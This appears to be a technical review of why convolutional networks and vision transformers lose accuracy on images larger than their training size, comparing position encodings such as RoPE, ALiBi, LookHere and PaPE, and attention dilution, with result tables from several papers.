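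This may help explain why Touvron and colleagues saw accuracy drop just after each multiple of 32, with a large drop after 256, when they tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on images that grew one pixel at a time. They attributed the drops to the final feature map gaining a row and a column, but 257 pixels is also a size at which padding falls evenly, which the network had never encountered in training. They tested only multiples of 32 from then on, which is good practice for comparing convolutional networks across sizes.

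### Filters with a fixed reach

A convolutional filter has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers a smaller fraction of the scene's width as resolution rises. *A neural operator view on U-Nets for inverse imaging problems* (Auras, Burger and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as the fraction m/n, where m is the filter's width in pixels and n is the image's. A 3-pixel filter covers 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image and 0.3% at 896. Stacking layers extends the reach, but the total is still a fixed number of pixels, so even a unit deep in the network covers less of an object when the object takes up more pixels.

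Auras and colleagues tested this loss of accuracy in U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again, often to repair or reconstruct pictures. The networks had to remove streaks from simulated X-ray scans of random ellipses. The researchers trained ten copies of each network at 64, 128 or 256 pixels and measured the error at other sizes. The standard U-Nets did best at their training size but worked on a wider range of sizes than the researchers had expected. Resizing the input to the training size drastically improved the results at other sizes.

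They also built a U-Net whose filters span a fixed fraction of the image instead of a fixed number of pixels. Versions trained at a single size worked well on larger images, and resizing the input nearly always made their results worse. This fits the idea that filters' fixed reach in pixels is part of the problem, but this network also has far more parameters than the standard one (363 million against 32 million), which could affect the comparison. The images were also of ellipses, which are very different from photographs.

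Adding layers would also extend the network's reach. Auras and colleagues point out that if the layers act like steps in simulating a physical process, a finer grid requires more steps, but a standard U-Net has a fixed number. Recurrent convolutional networks, which researchers have tried on mazes, can add steps at test time by reusing the same filters.

### Recent networks

Few tests of recent convolutional networks use images larger than the training size. The clearest figures come from *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on general-purpose image models that also evaluates ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. It reports results for ConvNeXt networks trained in the ordinary way, on labelled images, and tested at 256 and 512 pixels. The test sets include ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

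| Network | ImageNet with corrected labels, 256 → 512 | ObjectNet, 256 → 512 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 87.3% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.9% → 86.8% | 50.8% → 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.3% → 87.8% | 53.6% → 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.6% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 47.7% |

All four networks lose accuracy, the smallest one most, and the losses are much larger on the unusual photographs. Two test sizes are too few to show where accuracy peaks. The paper also reports results for ConvNeXts trained to imitate a much larger DINOv3 model, and these improve as image size increases. The large version goes from 88.9% to 89.4% on ImageNet and from 59.3% to 65.2% on ObjectNet. But DINOv3's recipe for training such smaller models ends with a phase on crops of 512 and 768 pixels, so this is not extrapolation.

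Other evidence is more limited. *VMamba* (2024) compares ConvNeXt with its own state-space model at increasing image sizes. Papers that introduce new convolutional networks often include a score at 384 pixels. *OverLoCK* (2025), for example, reports 86.2% for its own network and 85.1% for a ConvNeXt of similar size. However, networks are often fine-tuned at 384 pixels before being tested there, and a single score cannot show how accuracy changes as images grow.

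## Why do position encodings fail when a vision transformer gets more patches?

Most vision transformers encode position in one of four ways: a learned table, fixed sine and cosine waves, learned biases for the offset between two patches, or RoPE. Going from 224 to 1,024 pixels enlarges the grid from 14 patches per side to 64, so every encoding has to handle positions or distances that never occurred in training.

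### Learned tables

Interpolating the trained table over a 64 by 64 grid keeps the overall layout, so a patch near the centre of the picture still gets a vector for the centre. But each side now has about 4.6 times as many patches over the same span, so neighbouring patches get nearly identical vectors instead of clearly different ones.

Interpolation that shortens the vectors, as in the DeiT results, can reduce accuracy even with fine-tuning. It lowered DeiT's accuracy by more than 6%, according to *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers*. Interpolation also breaks the finer structure in some tables. Hiera, a transformer whose early layers compute attention inside small windows, learns a table with a pattern that repeats in every window. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) shows that interpolation stretches this pattern while the windows stay the same size, so the pattern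 no longer lines up with the windows. Accuracy was low even after fine-tuning.

In *CAPE*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) used identical settings to train base-size transformers with and without a table of position encodings at 224 pixels, then tested them at up to 672 pixels, interpolating the table to fit. At 672 pixels, the model with the interpolated table was about as accurate as the one without position encodings. The researchers suspect that interpolation was to blame.

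### Sine and cosine waves

A sinusoidal encoding represents position p by sin(ωp) and cos(ωp) at a range of frequencies ω, so it needs no interpolation because the formula works for any p. But if the encoding numbers the patches, a position beyond those used in training produces a combination of values that the network has never processed. In the *Conditional Positional Encodings* tests, the smallest DeiT lost 1.5 points of accuracy with a sinusoidal encoding when the resolution rose from 224 to 384 pixels, more than it lost with its learned table.

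Likhomanenko and colleagues scaled the coordinates so that every image runs from −1 to 1, however many patches it has. A larger grid then stays within the range used in training, but its coordinates are closer together. Their full method also shifts and rescales the coordinates at random during training, which discourages the network from relying on exact positions. At 672 pixels, it scored up to 25 points higher than the interpolated table.

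### Learned relative biases

A relative bias depends on the offset between two patches instead of their absolute positions. The model learns one number T for each offset and adds it to the attention score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + T(Δx, Δy)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical offsets between patches i and j. On a 14 by 14 grid, each runs from −13 to 13, so the table has 27 × 27 = 729 entries. A 64 by 64 grid has 127 × 127 = 16,129 possible offsets, most of which have no trained value. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes filling the missing entries with zeros. This may cause problems if the trained table lowers the scores of distant patches, because the zeros would leave the scores of even more distant patches unchanged.

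Some transformers limit the problem by computing attention inside windows, which keeps offsets small. Others replace the table with a rule that gives a value for any distance or direction, as ALiBi, LookHere and the parabolic encoding from Øhrstrøm and colleagues do.

### Rotary encoding

RoPE also works with offsets, but it multiplies instead of adding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, called channels here, and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Take a single row of patches. Suppose that one channel of the query for patch n is an arrow with length |q| and angle α, and that the same channel of the key for patch m has length |k| and angle β. RoPE turns the query's arrow by nθ and the key's arrow by mθ, where θ is a fixed angle per patch. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this channel contributes

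q′ · k′ = |q| |k| cos((α + nθ) − (β + mθ)) = |q| |k| cos(α − β + (n − m)θ)

to the attention score. The positions n and m appear only as the difference n − m. Moving both patches by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

A patch's position in an image has two coordinates, so axial RoPE uses half of the channels for columns and half for rows. In a base-size transformer, each attention head then has 16 channels per direction, and Heo and colleagues set the angles of these channels to θ_t = 100^(−t/16) radians per patch, for t from 0 to 15.

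The channel with t = 8 turns by 0.1 radians per patch. Offsets reach 13 during training, so the angle never exceeds 1.3 radians. For a query and key that start at the same angle, the cosine falls from 1 at offset 0 to 0.27 at offset 13. On a grid 64 patches wide, the cosine keeps falling to about −1 at offset 31, then rises to 0.28 at offset 50 and about 1 at offset 63, where the angle of 6.3 radians is almost a full turn. In this channel, the cosine for a patch at the far side of the image is therefore almost the same as for one right beside the query.

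Other channels rotate at different speeds, so their angles usually distinguish the two patches. But with these settings, only the three fastest channels complete a full turn within 13 patches. Six more do so when the grid grows to 64. The seven slowest never do, but their angles still reach almost five times their maximum in training. The network therefore has to process combinations of angles that its weights never adapted to.

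Some studies squeeze the positions at test time, which is the same as dividing every θ by the ratio of the grid widths, here 64/14 or about 4.6. Our channel then turns by 0.022 radians per patch and reaches only 1.4 radians at offset 63, close to its trained range, but neighbouring patches become harder to tell apart. *ExtraVAR* (2026) notes that this kind of position interpolation preserves coarse geometry but can compress the fast channels too much at large scaling factors. YaRN, a method from language models, leaves the fast channels unchanged, slows the slow ones and blends the two treatments for the channels in between.

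Whether squeezing the positions is right also depends on why the image is larger. If it shows the same scene in finer detail, a dog's head and tail are 4.6 times as many patches apart as in training, and squeezing restores the original distance. If it shows more of the scene at the same pixel density, the head and tail are the same number of patches apart as in training, and squeezing makes them seem too close.

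### RoPE at larger test sizes

Heo and colleagues compared position encodings on ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, training each model on ImageNet at 224 pixels for 400 epochs and testing it at sizes from 96 to 512. Besides axial RoPE, they tested mixed RoPE, which rotates each channel by θ_x per column and θ_y per row. The model learns both angles separately for each head and layer. A mixed channel can respond to a diagonal offset, whereas an axial channel responds only to rows or columns. The learned angles add about 0.01% to the parameters of ViT-B.

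| Model | Learned table, 224 → 512 | Axial RoPE, 224 → 512 | Mixed RoPE, 224 → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.4% → 75.4% | 80.9% → 76.1% | 80.9% → 79.1% |
| ViT-B | 83.4% → 80.5% | 83.6% → 82.0% | 83.8% → 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 84.6% → 82.2% | 84.7% → 84.0% | 84.8% → 84.7% |

Mixed RoPE loses the least accuracy at every model size, and with it ViT-L scores almost the same at 224 and 512 pixels. Heo and colleagues credit the diagonal channels rather than the learned angles, but their ablation only partly supports this. Making the angles in axial RoPE learnable improved ViT-S by 1.7 points at 512 pixels, and mixing the axes added another 1.3. For ViT-B, the gains were 0.3 and 0.6.

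Larger models lose less in this table, but that may not be a general rule. *Conditional Positional Encodings* found the opposite for models with learned position embeddings, trained with the original DeiT recipe. Going from 224 to 384 pixels, the tiny model lost 1.0 points, the small one 1.8 and the base one 2.1.

Replacing relative biases helped less. Heo and colleagues also trained three sizes of Swin Transformer, which computes attention in windows, and enlarged the windows for bigger test images. When the test resolution rose from 224 to 384 pixels, the largest Swin lost 2.1 points with learned biases and 1.6 with mixed RoPE. The two encodings differed even less in the other two sizes, so most of the loss in Swin does not seem to come from the biases.

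RoPE's advantage over the learned table does not last on much larger images. In *nD-RoPE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-S at up to 1,024 pixels. Their encoding uses fixed channels in three directions 120 degrees apart, at several speeds, so that it favours neither rows nor columns. They applied YaRN to both their encoding and the RoPE baselines.

| Encoding on ViT-S | 224 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 with YaRN |
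|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table, interpolated | 80.5% | 75.4% | 64.5% | 51.0% | not applicable |
| Axial RoPE | 80.9% | 76.1% | 53.9% | 20.6% | 48.0% |
| Mixed RoPE | 80.9% | 79.1% | 54.7% | 16.6% | 43.5% |
| nD-RoPE | 81.1% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 35.5% | 68.5% |

Without YaRN, the learned table overtakes axial RoPE between 512 and 640 pixels and mixed RoPE between 640 and 768. At 1,024 pixels it is more accurate than all three rotary encodings. Interpolating the table always gives vectors within the trained range, even if they are coarse, while unadjusted RoPE keeps producing angles the model did not see in training. *GridPE* (2024) describes a similar gradual decline for a learned table on ViT-S, although that table stayed less accurate than the other encodings.

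YaRN raises axial RoPE's score by 27 points at 1,024 pixels without changing any weights, so out-of-range angles cause much of RoPE's collapse. Mixed RoPE is the best of the older encodings at 512 pixels but the worst at 1,024. Li and colleagues suggest the cause is its learned angles, which had drifted into an uneven cluster of slow channels in the layer they examined. Those angles would suit the training grid but work poorly over longer distances, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the angles.

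The 20-point lead of nD-RoPE with YaRN calls for some caution. Li and colleagues chose one set of YaRN settings by grid search and used it for every encoding, but do not state which encoding or images they searched on. Their model also has 6% more parameters than the learned-table version. The baseline scores for axial and mixed RoPE match those of Heo and colleagues to the first decimal at every size both papers tested, so they probably come from the same trained models and do not independently replicate the earlier result. On video classification, the lead of nD-RoPE over axial RoPE with YaRN at 1,024 pixels was only 1.3 points. Even on photographs, the model's 68.5% is far below its 81.1% at 224 pixels.

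ViT-5 (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a transformer that uses both RoPE and a learned table, seems to hold its accuracy well over a moderate range of resolutions. The paper reports that the model, trained at 224 pixels, had no noticeable loss up to 512 pixels, while the accuracy of DeiT-III, which has only a learned table, fell quickly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RoPE, because ViT-5 also has registers and different normalisation layers. Removing RoPE alone lowered accuracy by 0.16 to 0.34 points at the training size, but the paper includes no such test on larger images.

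The team kept the learned table because they argue that a model with only RoPE cannot distinguish an image from a copy with its patches in mirrored order. The formula for RoPE does not support this, because mirroring turns an offset of 3 into −3, which changes cos(α − β + 3θ) into cos(α − β − 3θ), and these generally differ. Heo and colleagues found that adding a learned table to mixed RoPE raised ViT-S accuracy from 55.7% to 58.5% at 96 pixels but lowered it from 79.1% to 78.5% at 512.

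### Where the network keeps position

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied how position is stored in nine trained models: four with learned position tables, four with RoPE and one with both. For the learned-table models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. About 20 of the 3,840 features encoded position. Most of these responded to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid like map coordinates.

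Setting these position features to zero near the start of one model reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying each patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%. Zeroing an equal number of random features left it at 99.1%. Later layers did not restore the lost information. Moving the position features between patches of the same image lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than exchanging them with those of the patch at the same position in another image, so the models use these features to classify images.

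The RoPE models had no comparable features. Their position information came from the rotations. With only the row rotations switched off, a patch's row could be read no better than chance, while its column remained mostly readable. Every layer applies the rotations again, so the network can recover lost position information. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six of twelve layers and then restored them, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure.

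This difference may explain why the two encodings fail differently on larger grids. A learned table is added only once, so later layers have no second source for correcting a blurred coordinate. RoPE supplies position information at every layer, but on a large grid every layer also receives the same unfamiliar angles. The study does not test this explanation directly, since nearly all its measurements use 224-pixel images.

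It also found that RoPE models rely on the image border. Although rotations encode only the offsets between patches, a classifier could identify the absolute row or column of patches at the edge 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 14% to 56% at the centre. The farthest patch from an edge is six patches away on a 14-wide grid and 31 on a 64-wide grid, so the border may be less help in locating patches on the larger grid, as may also happen with zero padding in a convolutional network.

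A vision transformer can encode each patch's position accurately and still classify images poorly. In the model with both a position table and rotations, switching off the rotations raised the accuracy of reading out a patch's exact position from 85.1% to 88.6%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The attention layers had learned to use the rotations to choose which patches to combine, and the table could not replace the rotations for that purpose.

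### Losses that position does not explain

In the *CAPE* experiments, the model without any position encoding did about as badly at 672 pixels as the model with the interpolated table. Something other than the position encoding must therefore reduce accuracy when the number of patches grows.

Text recognition offers a second test, in which the image grows wider while the characters stay the same size. *Out-of-Length Scene Text Recognition* (Raisi and Zelek, 2026) studied a model that applies two-dimensional RoPE to the image. The model was trained on images of up to 25 characters and tested on photographs with 26 to 106. It got 73% to 85% of characters wrong on the wider images, even when only the first 25 were scored. On the full task, rescaling RoPE's angles reduced the character error rate by at most 2 to 4 points, and a short fine-tuning run reduced it by 6 to 8 points on the hardest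 images.

Cutting the wide image into overlapping pieces of the training width worked much better than any adjustment to the positions. The unchanged model read each piece separately, and an algorithm joined the results. The share of texts read entirely correctly rose from near zero to about 43%. With this method, the model also doesn't have to write out longer texts than it saw in training, so the gain does not measure the effect of image width alone. Still, Raisi and Zelek conclude that the main problem is that the model's internal representation of the image degrades when it has to process more tokens than in training.

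## Do attention rules based on distance and direction extend to larger images?

One way to limit the effect of extra tokens is to make attention depend on distance, so that faraway patches count for little however many patches lie in between. Learned relative biases can do this only for offsets that occur in training. In tests by Fuller and colleagues, the accuracy of BEiT v2, a large public classifier that uses these biases, fell from 88.0% at 224 pixels to 5.2% at 1,024. ALiBi, LookHere and the parabolic encoding PaPE use a formula instead of a learned table to calculate a term for any offset on any grid, and add it to the attention score before softmax.

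### A penalty for distance

ALiBi comes from language models, where distance is the number of tokens between two words. The two-dimensional version uses the straight-line distance between patches i and j, measured in patches:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d − m_h · dist(i, j)

The slope m_h differs between heads, so some heads attend mostly to nearby patches and others attend more widely. With a slope of 1/2, a patch 10 steps away has 5 subtracted from its score, which multiplies its unnormalized weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. That factor is the same on a 14 by 14 grid and on a 64 by 64 grid.

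The penalty also limits how many patches a head can draw on. If every patch matched the query equally well, then even in an infinitely large image their total weight would be about 2π/m² times that of the query's own patch, where m is the slope. That is equivalent to about 25 patches for a slope of 1/2 and about 400 for a slope of 1/8. A 224-pixel image has only 196 patches, so a head with a gentle slope still draws on more patches as the image grows.

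### Pointing heads in a direction

LookHere, the encoding that Fuller and colleagues designed, keeps the distance penalty and adds a mask. Each masked head points in one direction and ignores everything outside its field of view:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d − m(l, h) · dist(i, j), if j lies in the field of view of head h from patch i

s_ij = −∞, otherwise

Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero. The slope m(l, h) is the product of a layer factor, a head factor and one global factor. In a base-size transformer (ViT-B), eight of the twelve heads in each layer are directional, one each for up, down, left, right and the four diagonals, and the other four have no mask. The directional heads have a field of view of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, depending on the version. The model uses no other position information.

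The reasoning behind the mask is that trained heads often learn simple spatial patterns, such as gathering information from the area above each patch. New or stretched position vectors can disrupt these learned patterns, but a pattern fixed by hand works the same way on any grid.

Fuller and colleagues made the most careful comparison of these ideas, with 80 training runs. All the models are ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, trained for 150 epochs at 224 pixels. The last column shows accuracy after five more epochs at 384 pixels.

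| Encoding | 224 | 384 | 512 | 1,024 | 384, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LookHere, 45° | 81.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 83.1% |
| LookHere, 90° | 81.0% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| LookHere, 180° | 81.3% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| ALiBi | 79.5% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Learned table | 79.5% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 55.7% | 81.5% |
| Axial RoPE | 80.4% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 51.4% | 82.3% |
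| Learned relative biases | 79.9% | 78.0% | 72.6% | 36.8% | 82.0% |

LookHere's 45-degree version gains 1.3 points between 224 and 384 pixels, the largest gain from extrapolation that Fuller and colleagues found in the literature. At 1,024 pixels it leads RoPE by 21.7 points, the paper's headline figure. RoPE is a weak baseline at that size, though, and the lead over ALiBi, the strongest of the other encodings, is 9.5 points. The lead over RoPE is nearly as large, at 20.2 points, on the natively large photographs of ImageNet-HR, so it does not come from better handling of enlarged images.

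Accuracy when extrapolating is a poor guide to accuracy after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, learned relative biases are the worst encoding at 1,024 pixels and trail ALiBi by 1.4 points at 384. After fine-tuning at 384, they beat ALiBi.

### Parabolas that depend on the patch

ALiBi and LookHere apply the same penalty whatever a patch shows. In PaPE, Øhrstrøm and colleagues let each patch's content set the shape of its own penalty. Along a single row of patches, the added term is a parabola in the offset x:

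a·x² + b·x, with a below zero

The parabola opens downwards and peaks at x = −b/(2a). With a = −0.02 and b = 0.2, it peaks five patches to the right of the query, where it adds 0.5 to the score. At an offset of 13, the largest in training, it subtracts 0.8, and at 63 it subtracts 67. The size of a controls how quickly attention falls off, and the sign of b controls whether the peak is to the left or right of the query.

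The full version sums 50 parabolas. If r_i is the position of patch i (its column and row) and z_i is its token, the score before the usual division by √d is

S_ij = q_i · k_j + Σ_ℓ (a_iℓ u_ℓ² + b_iℓ u_ℓ)

where u = W (r_j − r_i), a_i = −softplus(W_a z_i) and b_i = W_b z_i. The matrices W, W_a and W_b are learned. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is always positive, so every a is negative and no parabola can open upwards. A token can still push a close to zero and set b to zero, which removes the penalty and leaves ordinary attention over the whole image.

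The squared distance also works with fast attention software because it can be written as a dot product. Along one axis, a(r_j − r_i)² expands to a·r_i² − 2a·r_i·r_j + a·r_j², which is the dot product of (a·r_i², −2a·r_i, a) and (1, r_j, r_j²). The first vector depends only on the query and the second only on the key, so the software can process the term as 10 extra entries in each query and key. The straight-line distance in ALiBi and LookHere contains a square root and cannot be split this way, so it usually requires the full matrix of scores, which has about 200 million entries per layer in a ViT-B at 1,024 pixels.

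Øhrstrøm and colleagues trained ViT-B models for 300 epochs at 224 pixels and changed nothing at test time:

| Encoding | 224 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaPE | 80.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% | 74.9% |
| LookHere | 80.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| ALiBi | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| PaPE without direction | 80.0% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| Learned table | 79.2% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.4% | 57.3% |
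| Axial RoPE | 80.3% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 42.3% |
| Mixed RoPE | 80.0% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 43.4% | 17.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 79.9% | 72.6% | 57.5% | 27.2% | 9.3% |

PaPE is up to 1.1 points more accurate between 320 and 512 pixels than at its training size, and 0.1 points less accurate at 640. It also leads at 1,024 pixels on three other test sets, including ObjectNet, where it scores 26.9% and LookHere scores 19.1%.

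PaPE's 10.5-point lead over LookHere probably overstates the difference between the two designs. LookHere scored 64.4% in this comparison, but between 69.2% and 73.2% in its own study, where Fuller and colleagues trained for half as long and tuned the global slope for each test size. PaPE's 74.9% is only 1.7 points above the top of that range, although the two figures come from different codebases.

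Scores at 1,024 pixels can also change a lot when a model is retrained. When Øhrstrøm and colleagues gave the direction-free version of PaPE more parameters, its accuracy changed by 0.2 points at 224 pixels but fell from 58.6% to 45.7% at 1,024. Gaps of a few points at the largest sizes are therefore weak evidence that one encoding is better than another.

### What distance, direction and content each add

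Both teams retrained their models with parts removed. PaPE's ablations use the small transformer, ViT-S, and LookHere's use ViT-B with a 90-degree field of view, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

| Model | Change | 224 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaPE, ViT-S | none | 79.2% | 69.8% |
| | no distance term | 77.2% | 30.1% |
| | a may be positive | 78.6% | 36.0% |
| | no direction term | 78.7% | 59.5% |
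| | same a and b for every token | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| LookHere, ViT-B | none | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| | no distance penalty | 80.2% | 44.4% |
| | distance squared | 81.0% | 65.1% |
| | global slope four times steeper | 80.9% | 55.2% |
| | layer slopes learned | 81.4% | 66.1% |

Distance matters most in both models. Without the distance penalty, LookHere's masks do worse at 1,024 pixels than the learned table did in the same study. Direction comes next, accounting for 10.3 points in PaPE. For LookHere, the fairest estimate is the 8.0-point gap between the 90-degree version and ALiBi. Fuller and colleagues also tried replacing the −∞ in the mask with no penalty, and accuracy dropped to 40.5%. That change does more than remove direction, because it penalises patches inside the field of view but not those outside it.

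Letting each token set its own penalty adds 5.8 points to PaPE. No comparable figure exists for LookHere, whose penalties ignore content by design.

Most of these changes barely affect accuracy at the training size of 224 pixels. Fuller and colleagues conclude that LookHere is robust to the choice of slope, and this holds at 224 pixels, where models with global slopes from one-eighth to four times the default score within about 0.2 points of one another. But at 1,024 pixels, the same models range from 55.2% to 72.5%, even after retuning the slope at that size.

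Attention maps show more directly how the heads behave. Fuller and colleagues averaged maps over 5,000 images and showed one head each from models with learned relative biases, ALiBi and LookHere. At 224 pixels, all three heads gather information from above the query patch. On larger images, the first two gather it from other parts of the image, while the LookHere head keeps its pattern. The researchers picked these heads because they behave alike at 224 pixels, so the maps illustrate the explanation but don't show how common this change is.

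At 1,024 pixels, squeezing the positions at test time helps RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding but hurts every encoding that uses a distance rule, including ALiBi. PaPE drops from 74.9% to 54.8% and LookHere from 64.4% to 59.0%. With squeezed positions, each head covers the same part of the scene as in training, but with about 21 times as many patches.

For these encodings, keeping the number of patches in view close to what it was in training seems to matter more than covering the same part of the scene. That would fit Bruce's finding that attention becomes diluted as the number of patches grows. The slopes that Fuller and colleagues tuned for each test size also support this. Covering the same part of the scene at 1,024 pixels would require a global slope of about 0.22 times the default, but the best value was 0.6 times the default for LookHere and 1.6 times for ALiBi, a steeper penalty than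 ALiBi had in training.

### The disagreement over mixed RoPE

Results conflict on whether mixed RoPE, which learns its angles for rows and columns, is more accurate than axial RoPE. Heo and colleagues found it at least as accurate at every size they tested, from 224 to 512 pixels. Øhrstrøm and colleagues found it less accurate at every size from 224 to 1,024. With ViT-B at 512 pixels, mixed RoPE leads by 0.9 points in the first study and trails by 4.6 in the second.

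Beyond 512 pixels, the results agree. In Li and colleagues' ViT-S results, mixed RoPE is also behind axial RoPE at 1,024 pixels. Heo and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for their recipe over the range they tested, but it doesn't extend to much larger images.

The most likely cause, as Li and colleagues suggested, is that the learned angles suit the training grid and work poorly over longer distances.

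Øhrstrøm and colleagues' squeezing test supports this explanation but suggests that long offsets are not the only problem. At 320 pixels, squeezing lowers axial RoPE's score by 0.3 points and mixed RoPE's by 7.5, whereas it should help both about equally if long offsets were the only cause. Squeezed patches sit at fractional positions, so the learned angles seem to suit the exact spacing of the training grid as well as its size. At 1,024 pixels, squeezed mixed RoPE reaches only 42.9%, compared with 59.8% for squeezed axial RoPE.

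Learning an attention rule's parameters can reduce accuracy on larger images even when accuracy at the training size barely changes. Learning LookHere's layer slopes raised accuracy slightly at 224 pixels but lowered it by 5.5 points at 1,024. Allowing PaPE's parameter *a* to be positive lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at 224 pixels and 33.8 at 1,024. However, learned angles improved Heo and colleagues' axial RoPE at 512 pixels, and the two studies of mixed RoPE suggest that the outcome depends on the training recipe.

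### A mask that multiplies

VIOLIN, the addition to attention from *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, multiplies scores instead of subtracting from them. It numbers the patches along eight paths through the image, such as a snake that runs back and forth across the rows. If n_c(i, j) is the number of steps between patches i and j along path c, then

s_ij = α · M_ij · (q_i · k_j) / √d

M_ij = the average over the eight paths of γ_c raised to the power n_c(i, j)

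Each head learns the strength α and a decay factor γ_c between 0 and 1 for each path. These parameters add less than 0.0015% to the parameter count of a ViT-B. The formula works for any grid.

Two features of the formula could cause trouble on large images. First, the number of steps between two patches depends on the width of the grid. A patch and the one directly below it are on average 14 steps apart along the snake on a 14-wide grid and 64 steps apart on a 64-wide grid, so the same offset gets a different penalty. Second, the formula multiplies a distant patch's score, which pushes it towards zero, whereas ALiBi pushes it towards −∞. A patch with a score of zero still has a weight of e⁰ = 1 before normalisation, so a patch that started with a score of −3 gains weight. On a large grid, thousands of distant patches could each keep a modest weight.

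The published tests don't show whether this matters, because they stop at 512 pixels and the results appear only as plots. In the plots, a version of VIOLIN without a position table performs slightly worse than the standard model at 224 pixels and better at larger sizes. With a table, VIOLIN keeps or widens its lead at most sizes.

At the training size, VIOLIN raises DeiT-S accuracy from 79.8% to 80.7%, but the VIOLIN model also replaces the class token with an average over all patches. The gain is 0.5 points when both models use the average and 0.3 when both use the class token. A simpler mask based on the number of rows plus columns between patches reached 80.4%, so the eight paths add little beyond plain distance. For DeiT-B the gain is 0.1 points, which the paper attributes to larger models learning locality from the data.

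### Larger models and other tasks

The same explanation raises the question of whether distance rules would help big models trained on large collections of images. The published experiments do not test this, because Fuller and colleagues and Øhrstrøm and colleagues trained nothing larger than ViT-B and used only ImageNet. Some public models without a distance rule are more accurate at 1,024 pixels than any LookHere or PaPE model. EVA, a giant transformer with extensive pre-training, falls from 88.8% at 224 pixels to 78.3% at 1,024. It loses 10.4 points, compared with 5.7 for PaPE and 7.9 for the 45-degree LookHere, so a distance rule might still reduce its losses.

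*What DINO saw* (2026) describes a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels, that uses ALiBi in place of the learned position table. This version's patch features degrade at high resolution, while those of the original DINOv2 and of DINOv3 hold up well. ALiBi still gave slightly more coherent features than no position encoding. The evidence consists of pictures of the features, and the comparison with the original DINOv2 does not isolate the encoding because that model trained on images of up to 518 pixels. The paper also finds that training at several scales was necessary for the features to separate parts of an object, such as a head from a body, across image sizes.

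Nearly all the measured gains from distance rules are in classification, where one label covers the whole image and a local view may be enough. Both teams also tested tasks that require an answer for each region, but only after further training, so those scores do not measure extrapolation. The differences are small. In object detection with models trained at 640 pixels, PaPE scored 38.9 out of 100 and RoPE 38.8. When Fuller and colleagues fine-tuned their models to label every pixel of street scenes, RoPE scored 75.5 and the three versions of LookHere scored between 74.4 and 75.1.

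LookHere's directions and slopes are also designed by hand for flat images, and Øhrstrøm and colleagues left it out of their video and 3D tests because it has no simple extension to those inputs. PaPE does extend to them, but it has 13% more parameters and takes about 14% more time per image. Using 8 parabolas instead of 50 avoids most of this overhead, adding only 2% to the parameters, but it lowers ViT-S accuracy at 1,024 pixels from 69.8% to 68.2%.

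## Does attention spread too thinly when there are more patches?

A distance penalty limits how many patches an attention head can draw on. Ordinary attention has no such limit, because softmax divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in the image. If the number of patches rises while the scores stay in the same range, each patch gets less weight. Researchers call this dilution or dispersion.

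A simplified head shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that for some query, one key matters and 196 others do not, and that the others all have the same score. If g is the top key's lead over them, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + 196)

When g = ln 196, or about 5.3, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the top key holds half the weight. At 896 pixels, the same head has 3,136 other keys. If the scores don't change, the top key's weight falls to 196 / (196 + 3,136), or about 6%, and the other 94% goes to irrelevant keys.

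Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable with enough tokens. If every score lies within a range of width δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens. A transformer's scores stay within such a range when its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, the measured range averaged 5.7 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. With that range, a single token can hold up to about 60% of the weight among 197 tokens, but no more than 9% among 3,137.

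The same team trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Finding a maximum is close to a worst case for dilution, since the answer depends on one item however many there are. Recognising a dog is different, because going from 224 to 896 pixels gives sixteen times as many patches of the dog as well as of the background. The theorem shows that individual weights must shrink, but it doesn't show that a classifier must get worse.

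### How attention changes in trained classifiers

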